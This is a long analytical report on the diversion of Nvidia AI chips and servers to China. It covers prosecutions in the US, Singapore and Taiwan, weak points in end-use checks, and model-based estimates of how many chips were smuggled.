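When a seller asks where chips are going, the buyer usually answers in writing. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order that failed at this stage. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million, including 600 with a chip that needed a licence for China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other heavily restricted country. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. Prosecutors allege that he and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, intended the servers for China all along.

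The order began to fail because English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email before a compliance review. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. In February the chip designer could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. In April English tried again with the same seller, ordering 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signing another certificate, but that deal also failed.

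The certificates did not stop the sale, because any buyer willing to smuggle is also willing to sign a false statement. They may still help in court, since a signed falsehood is evidence of intent. An attempt to find the customer in Thailand did work, and it was made by a company other than the one taking the order. The defendants also made detection easy by including their Chinese partner on the email. The seller had already accepted more than $20 million by the time it raised the problem. The Justice Department does not explain why the same man was able to open talks on a second order two months after the failed check.

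People can also create the paperwork after the goods have moved. In a related Houston investigation, BIS agents detained a shipment in New Jersey in May 2025. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's affidavit, accuses Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia technology company with a Chinese parent, of helping to prepare a false account of who owned the shipment. Messages in the affidavit show his colleagues choosing between several possible chains of sale and listing the contracts, purchase orders and invoices they would need to "fill in". Their notes described one supposed owner, a company registered in Colorado, as a shell that could not survive BIS scrutiny, and one suggestion was to build it a simple website. Yuan warned that the dates on the documents would not fit and that investigators "would definitely have doubts".

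The group expected its documents to fail if BIS compared them with bank records and dates. BIS was asking for an invoice and proof of payment only because it already had the goods. If the boxes had left the country, nobody in the US government would have had a reason to request either document. Yuan, like the other defendants who have not pleaded guilty, is presumed innocent.

### The warehouse and the export declaration

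The New Jersey shipment is the best-documented example of relabelling, which in this case took place before the chips left the United States. In *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), another BIS special agent sets out the case against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Prosecutors allege that Gong hired people to visit warehouses as "engineers", supposedly to test the equipment but actually to cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that agents could not find any trace of. The affidavit connects the operation to the Hong Kong logistics company that had sent Hsu money.

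Several people noticed something wrong. The orders sent to the warehouse company listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally includes. A company representative had watched at least one of the supposed tests, seen that everything in the boxes was marked Nvidia, and taken photographs. One of the men doing the relabelling told agents that he suspected it "was not a good thing". He had seen videos explaining that this kind of equipment could not go to China. He said he had done the same job four or five times.

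None of them appears to have reported it, and the affidavit gives no reason. The warehouse company earned money from storage and handling and was not the exporter. The worker was paid in cash or by check and had entered the country unlawfully, so he had reason to avoid officials. When agents interviewed the company's representative on 10 May 2025, they learned that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. An undercover agent watched the relabelling on 12 May, and BIS removed the goods the next day.

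The government had had its own warning signs for two months. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapters" bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto airport. The company declared that no licence was required and left the classification field empty on every form. O'Neill writes that an empty field is a known sign of possible diversion. The exporter named on the forms was another Colorado company. Its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and the contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

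Each of these facts was easy to check, but agents seem to have connected them only after learning about the warehouse. Customs officers have little reason to open a box of adapters going to Canada. An empty classification field is presumably common among ordinary goods, so it would not have singled out these shipments by itself. The exporter's name might have, but only if someone had looked into a company that was, on paper, selling a cheap, uncontrolled product to a friendly country.

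The people expecting the chips did not realise that the government had them. According to Fox, they thought the undercover agent had stolen the boxes and offered him $1 million to return them. Yuan allegedly supplied inspectors, at least four of them his own employees, to check that everything was there before the payment. The inspectors had an inventory that listed, among other things, 91 H200 baseboards, which would hold 728 chips. BIS formally detained the equipment on 28 May and valued the baseboards and servers at about $30.3 million.

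A second, much smaller shipment shows how unreliable a declared destination can be. An employee of Yuan's company who was already cooperating with investigators told them that Nvidia chips were in its Virginia office. Agents followed the boxes to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports. The packing slip listed a buyer in Germany, but BIS found that one of the alleged conspirators had registered the German company through the German consulate in China, using his Chinese passport. After the agents' visit, the paperwork was changed to list the goods as "contactors controller" for a company in Taipei. On 6 June, two days before the scheduled flight, BIS detained the shipment, which contained 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

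Within days, an official checking the German buyer would have been investigating the wrong country. BIS tracked these chips because it had an informant in the office where they started and agents who physically followed the boxes. That method can work very well for one pallet, but it takes a lot of staff time for only 85 chips.

### The transit country

US officials see much less once the chips arrive abroad. The Automated Export System records shipments leaving the United States but not those leaving Malaysia. A trader in Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence to send the servers on to China, but if he doesn't apply for one, he files no US form. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement only in July 2025, after the Tampa group had allegedly completed its two exports and after the period covered by Hsu's guilty plea.

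Until November 2026, the first leg of the shipment could also look lawful, since a declaration naming a locally owned buyer in Malaysia or Thailand contained nothing for BIS to review. Smugglers lied only about what would happen to the chips next. Shipping records in the Hao Global case show chips passing through Singapore and Malaysia on their way to China, but O'Neill cites those records as evidence that investigators gathered for the case and does not describe anyone in either country raising an alarm at the time.

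The Los Angeles case is an exception because an end-use check was carried out. The Department of Justice has charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, over exports by their company, ALX Solutions, between October 2022 and July 2025. The check, which took place in Singapore and failed, forms part of the case against the company. Such a check is hard to pass when the declared buyer has nothing to show the inspector, but prosecutors say the buyer in the Super Micro case had prepared something to show.

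### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Liaw and Sun were arrested in California, while Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public. The indictment does not name Super Micro, and the company is not a defendant.

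The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence for exports to China.

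Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department does not state how much of that total went to China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports tend to merge the two figures. For example, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) gives $2.5 billion as the value that the defendants conspired to divert. The number of servers is even less clear. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", but prosecutors say that the defendants staged thousands of dummies in place of real ones.

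The Justice Department does not explain why so much moved in those few weeks. They ended around 15 May, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in Southeast Asia had reason to fear that chips would soon be harder to get, though the timing may be a coincidence.

Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

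It was therefore sensible for the compliance team to ask where a company of this kind would put so many servers. If the allegations are true, the system failed because the men trying to increase sales could influence the answer. Liaw, a founder of the company, ran business development and sat on the board, so a compliance officer who doubted one of his largest customers was also doubting him. In the Thai case, the chip designer made its own attempt to verify the buyer, and the people pushing the order do not appear to have had an insider's help.

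In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had put out dummies, nonworking physical copies, in their place. The Justice Department has published photographs of rows of the dummies. Some were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to do a post-shipment verification. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the machines back into Super Micro boxes. According to AsiaOne, the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

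Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March had not included the obstruction count. His plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Patel expects Sun's plea to help the prosecution by giving it a cooperating witness, although no one has announced that Sun will testify.

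Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the conduct violated company policy and that the people involved had deceived the company. Super Micro cut its ties with all three defendants, and its independent directors opened an investigation. The company later fired several employees and maintained that senior management had not known about the transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. That claim can't be true of Liaw if prosecutors are right about him, because he was a senior vice president at the time. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over server exports to China, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

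### What an end-use check can establish

The December inspection came about seven months after the shipments in April and May. Even if the officer had spotted the dummies at once, the inspection would not have recovered those servers. It could have stopped later sales to Company-1, which might have mattered a great deal because the customer was spending more than a billion dollars a year. But the August audit should already have stopped those sales. The defendants allegedly reused some of the same dummies, which suggests that the audit had not exposed them.

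Sun and his partner were also able to prepare, so they evidently knew that someone was coming. This is hard to avoid while export control officers need consent for their visits, because asking for consent warns the buyer. A buyer who is hiding something may need only a few days to prepare.

A more basic problem is that inspectors look at boxes, labels and serial numbers, which are easy to compare with a shipping list but are also the easiest parts of a server to fake. The dummies did not work, so switching on a few machines chosen by the inspector would have exposed them. This is difficult in a warehouse, where servers sit in boxes without the power or cooling to run. But the use of a warehouse should itself have raised suspicion, because advanced servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, and a real data-centre company would be unlikely to store a large stock of them for months.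 A server in a box is also plainly not being used as its buyer declared.

It is not known whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not mention the result. BIS took part in the investigation that led to the charges three months later, but it has not disclosed when that investigation began, so the officer may have arrived already suspecting that the machines were fake. If the officer was deceived, other buyers that BIS has recorded as verified may also have shown its inspectors empty machines.

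The inspection was useful in a different way, because it gave prosecutors evidence of intent. In diversion cases, they often have only circumstantial evidence of what a seller knew, but it is much harder to claim ignorance after being filmed putting serial numbers on dummy servers before a government visit. The check forced people who might have stayed silent to act and to speak to a federal officer. ALX's failed check in Singapore also became part of a criminal case. Both checks helped to build a prosecution, but only after the chips had allegedly gone to China.

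Checks before shipment can do more, if a licence application triggers them. Company-1's ownership and location are not public, but if it was a locally owned company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, its orders would need a licence under the November 2026 rule. BIS could then ask for the same evidence of data-centre space that Super Micro's compliance team wanted.

It might also receive the same false leases. To check them, an officer would have to visit the named building before any servers left Taiwan and inspect its power supply, cooling and floor space. Copying a server case costs far less than building a data centre large enough for a $2.5 billion order.

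## How many chips are diverted

Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips have reached China without a licence. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade, searched public records for individual transactions and found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Both findings can be right because Epoch's estimate includes undetected transactions, while C4ADS counted only those it could document.

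*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed requiring notice of every export, reexport and change of owner. BIS could use these notices to build a record of where chips go after their first sale abroad. Without such a record, researchers rely on dealers' statements to reporters, public bodies' purchases, customs records and prosecutors' allegations.

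### What sellers say

Selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so dealers advertise them openly and some talk to journalists. The trade was small at first. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter the country that year. By mid-2024, the reported deals were much bigger. Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites interviews by the news site *The Information* with people in eight smuggling networks. Each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million. One broker's order from the same period was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including servers. At that price, the eight networks would have sold about 16,000 chips.

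The best-known press estimate comes from a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which put sales at more than $1 billion between April and July of that year. Sellers offered H100s, H200s and the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, on Chinese social media, and pictures of the goods showed the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus. The newspaper did not suggest that those companies knew about the sales. One distributor said there was "no shortage". Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, assuming that just over half were B200s.

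Multiplying that figure by four would not give a reliable estimate of a year's trade, because demand for smuggled chips probably changed during 2025. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, and Chinese companies that had relied on it needed a substitute. Washington eased the restriction in July, which seems to have reduced demand for smuggled chips. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not establish whether the illegal trade recovered.

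Sellers also have reasons to exaggerate, and several brokers may offer the same stock. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Interviews can also miss chips, because a company that imports them for its own use through its own foreign front has no reason to advertise.

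### What Chinese institutions buy

Public bodies in China publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some of these name the chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 for 56 chips, which cost 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each). Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals. In one contract, an institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

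These procurement records are strong evidence that an institution bought a particular chip, but weaker evidence that the chip was smuggled. Some A100s entered China lawfully before October 2022, and a contract signed in 2025 does not show when the hardware crossed the border. The records also cover only part of the market, because private companies don't have to publish what they buy.

Wider searches have found more buyers. In 2024 C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents with the *New York Times* and identified 12 state-affiliated purchasers of restricted Nvidia chips. Costello (2026), writing for the business-data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. The Chinese military was still buying A100s and H100s years after the controls began, often through notices that named the product. These records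 do not show how many chips were diverted in total, though even small military purchases matter.

### What customs offices record

When goods are shipped lawfully, both the exporting and importing countries record them. If a trader hides servers from Malaysian customs but declares them on arrival in China, where importing them is legal, the two countries' figures will differ. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

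In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI counts $2.5 billion worth of servers as about 80,000 chips. At the same ratio, the $3.2 billion difference would amount to about 100,000 chips moving through Malaysia alone. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures even when nobody is hiding them.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, extends the method to 2026 and finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises, as the article explains, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as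 an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. H200s sold lawfully through the United States could widen the gap in the same way.

Nanos and colleagues' better evidence is the price of servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia. Their average value was $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too much for ordinary office servers and about right for a machine with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. A customs code does not identify the chip inside a server, so Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public statistics infallible. Still, it is hard to think of a lawful product that would explain such prices on that route.

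Shipments into a transit country are much weaker evidence of how many chips are diverted. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's monthly exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Some of the hardware may have gone on to China, but Malaysia's data-centre boom and a rush to buy ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule could explain the rise without any diversion.

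### Why revenue billed to Singapore shows little

Nvidia's revenue figure for Singapore, which commentators have often cited as a sign of smuggling, counts sales billed there, wherever the goods are shipped. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore, which has little room for data centres. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. For example, an American company with a purchasing office in Singapore can buy servers through it for a data centre in Ohio.

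Some of the goods billed to Singapore may well have gone to China, but nobody can tell from the billing address how many did. The figure also leaves out smuggling that starts elsewhere. In the Houston case, Hsu ordered his chips from Lenovo inside the United States, so Nvidia would have recorded a sale to a reputable computer maker.

### How the models reach a total

CNAS published the first detailed estimate in June 2025. It put the number of chips that entered China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and records the total. The simulation covered two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order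 large numbers of chips directly from server builders and send some of them to China.

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of smuggled chips as well as their number. It put the hardware smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on dense 8-bit arithmetic, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two.

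Half of Epoch AI's model is based on alleged cases of diversion. Epoch counted cases reported in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and estimated that they involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 percent of that computing power, and neither quantity has been proved in court. For Super Micro, the model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. For Megaspeed, which imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware, it assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips did. The upper figure is the number of chips Nvidia could not find in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If none of the 50,000 went to China, the total for the listed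 cases falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

The model then allows for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total = diversion found ÷ share of diversion that gets found

If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all diverted chips, the total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 80 percent the total is about 190,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's estimate for this half of the model has a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. That is close to the range above, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median rate of 25 percent partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, as nobody has measured the rate for AI chips.

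The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The result is a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. It explains that averaging two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrower interval is fully justified only if the estimates rest on separate evidence, and their evidence overlaps somewhat. For example, some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale in China may have been the ones prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case.

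The table compares Epoch AI's results with CNAS's for 2024 and with those of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, for 2025. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
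| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria built on the CNAS figures, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS, so a mistake in the assumed number of chips per dealer would affect all three. Customs records, which are more independent, suggest that at least tens of thousands of chips went through Malaysia. This fits the lower and middle parts of the modelled ranges but doesn't rule out the top.

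Two later claims would put the total higher. According to Grunewald, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told *The Information* that she had helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China. It is unclear how many of those Megaspeed had bought. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts. That is at least 1.25 kilowatts for each of Epoch's 80,000 chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would mean roughly a million chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is difficult to check because SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers.

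### Why documented cases are so few

C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The contracts it studied cover six and a half months, and it counted only chips that the documents named. The 50 shipments in its data went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their average value was $268,000, less than the price of one modern eight-chip server.

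Searching trade data for the word "Nvidia" misses chips that smugglers declare as something else. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found AI chips in 72 servers that had been declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The shipment was worth about as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS found in three years of trade data. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, in October, that the shipper had declared as electric components.

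Criminal cases produce larger numbers because investigators can obtain bank records, messages and private contracts. But these cases take a long time, and prosecutors may keep them secret while building them. The public list of cases at the end of 2025 did not include the Super Micro charges, which now make up half of Epoch AI's total for alleged diversion. Other large cases may be missing for the same reason.

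### The share of China's computing power

Chinese companies can also get AI computing power lawfully, by buying permitted foreign chips, buying Chinese ones or renting chips abroad. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison with the first two. It puts alleged diversion at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of what China had lawfully imported or made itself by the end of 2025. That gives

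lawful imports and domestic chips = 300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,200,000

smuggled share = 660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

The share is 19 percent under the low estimate of 290,000 and 57 percent under the high estimate of 1.6 million.

CNAS's median estimates were lower, with smuggled chips making up 10 percent of the computing capacity China acquired in 2024 for training AI models (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the capacity for running them. Legal supply was still large that year, at about a million Nvidia chips, mostly models with reduced performance, according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. Counting chips makes the legal trade look larger than it was in computing power, because all the H20s China had imported before the 2025 restriction came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

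Washington allowed H200 sales to China only in December 2025, too recently for them to affect these shares. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since then. Their combined computing power is about 6 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

None of these calculations includes remote access to chips outside China. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company whose staff carried hard drives full of data to Malaysia and trained a model there on rented servers, so no chip entered China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still trying to map such rentals in August 2026, when they were generally legal.

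Grunewald, one of the CNAS researchers, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Epoch AI's figures would give a similar share if Chinese companies were renting about 400,000 H100-equivalents abroad. Smuggled and rented chips would then make up 47 percent of the larger total, and smuggled chips alone would make up 29 percent, down from 35 percent without the rentals. This calculation is only illustrative, because Grunewald was writing almost a year after the period that Epoch covers, but it shows how easily readers of a headline about "restricted chips" could mistake lawful rentals for smuggling.

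### Nvidia's account

In remarks Bloomberg published on 17 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He pointed out that the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants had just sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks, or about 16,000 chips at Epoch AI's ratio. The charges came ten months later, so Huang could not have learned of these shipments from public sources. But when he spoke, Singapore had already charged three men over suspected server diversion, and the press had been interviewing smugglers for almost a year.

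The machines' weight has not hindered smugglers much. The defendants allegedly used a logistics company and unmarked boxes, and Hsu ordered baseboards, which are much smaller than complete systems.

Nvidia's position is stronger if the question is what the courts have established. Hsu admitted to smuggling, and Epoch AI counts 1,776 of his chips as having reached China. Sun's guilty plea confirms that there was a conspiracy in the Super Micro case but does not establish how many servers it moved. No court has found a total close to 660,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimates that high depend on an assumed detection rate. Even so, the guilty pleas contradict the claim that there is no evidence. In October 2026, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials were reportedly pointing to gaps in Nvidia's own checks on smuggling. The following month, Bloomberg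 reported that Nvidia was expanding its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia to fight smuggling (cited in Grunewald).

The company has also argued that smuggled chips are of little use, because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. This argument has some merit. A buyer who can't return a faulty baseboard will lose capacity over time, and a large cluster needs networking equipment that the United States also controls. Epoch AI and CNAS estimate how many chips arrived, including any that no longer work, so their figures probably overstate the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

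But buyers behave as if the chips are useful. Chinese military bodies kept buying them for years. According to Grunewald, financing documents show that the AI company Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, although the developers could have rented those chips abroad. The prices are stronger evidence. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times what the server maker charged, and customers who pay that much without a warranty presumably expect the chips to work.

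## What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan can do under their own laws

A trader in Singapore who sends H100s to China without a US licence breaks US law, but exporting without a US licence is not in itself an offence under Singapore's law. The same is true in Malaysia and Taiwan. The US government can put the trader on the Entity List, or arrest him if he visits the United States. Local police can't charge him under the US Export Administration Regulations, so they have to find a local offence that covers some part of what he did.

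Host governments have powers on their own territory that BIS lacks. Police in Singapore have seized bank accounts, customs officers in Malaysia have opened crates, and prosecutors in Taiwan have persuaded a court to detain suspects during the investigation. The three governments have relied on quite different laws.

| | Law | Conduct it punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Penal Code, section 424B | Dishonestly telling a supplier something false, here about who would use the servers | 20 years per charge |
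| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010, section 12 | Shipping AI chips without notice when the shipper knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction | 10 years if deliberate, 5 if not |
| Taiwan | Breach of trust and document forgery | Betraying an employer's interests and producing false documents | 5 years, which prosecutors seek for four defendants |

### Singapore's fraud case

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant, and US officials began to investigate whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through other countries. American lawmakers urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and singled out Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). In February Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that the government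 would investigate companies that used deception to evade export controls they were subject to, and would act "in accordance with Singapore laws".

Singapore police arrested nine people and charged three of them in February 2025. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia, and that the tip had not come from any foreign government.

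The main defendants ran the Aperia group of companies. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive, Aaron Woon Guo Jie was head of sales and Jenny Lim, whom prosecutors charged in April 2026, was chief financial officer. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li Ming, a Chinese national, faces similar charges over a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. He allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that this company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was one of its employees, though police say he controlled it.

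During most of that period, a locally owned buyer in Singapore needed no US licence, but the big server companies still asked who would use the machines. Singapore can prosecute a buyer for lying in response, because a dishonest false statement to a supplier can be a serious crime in its own right under its Penal Code. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied about the end user, but not that the servers reached China or what US rules required at the time.

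This helps a great deal because Singapore's investigators could not trace the servers to their final destination. According to The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026), Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but that it was unclear whether they had stayed there. Without evidence that the servers had reached China, a charge of illegally exporting them there would have failed.

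The approach is weak because it depends on the buyer having deceived a supplier. If a reseller never asks who the end user is, the buyer has no need to lie. The charge is also harder to prove if the supplier's staff knew the truth, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, because the defence can argue that the buyer deceived nobody.

In July 2026, prosecutors accused Wei of putting about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which police have barred him from selling. Prosecutors also charged the three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life with fraud. They are the first companies charged in the investigation.

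The newest charges, brought on 13 November 2026, extend the case to the next buyers in the chain. Shi Bingzhe, a senior officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial, faces 41 charges. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the offences as money laundering by the companies, to which Shi allegedly consented. The reasoning is that if Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they are the proceeds of a crime. Anyone who buys them with reasonable grounds to believe this can be guilty of an offence.

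Under this theory, prosecutors may need to show only that a later buyer had reason to think the first purchase involved a lie, not what that buyer knew about the final destination. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, there were about 7,300 chips, which is small compared with the modelled estimates of total smuggling but large for a single chain of sales.

By April 2026, Singapore's police had investigated 22 individuals and companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). Five people and six companies now face charges. Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved $390 million in transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

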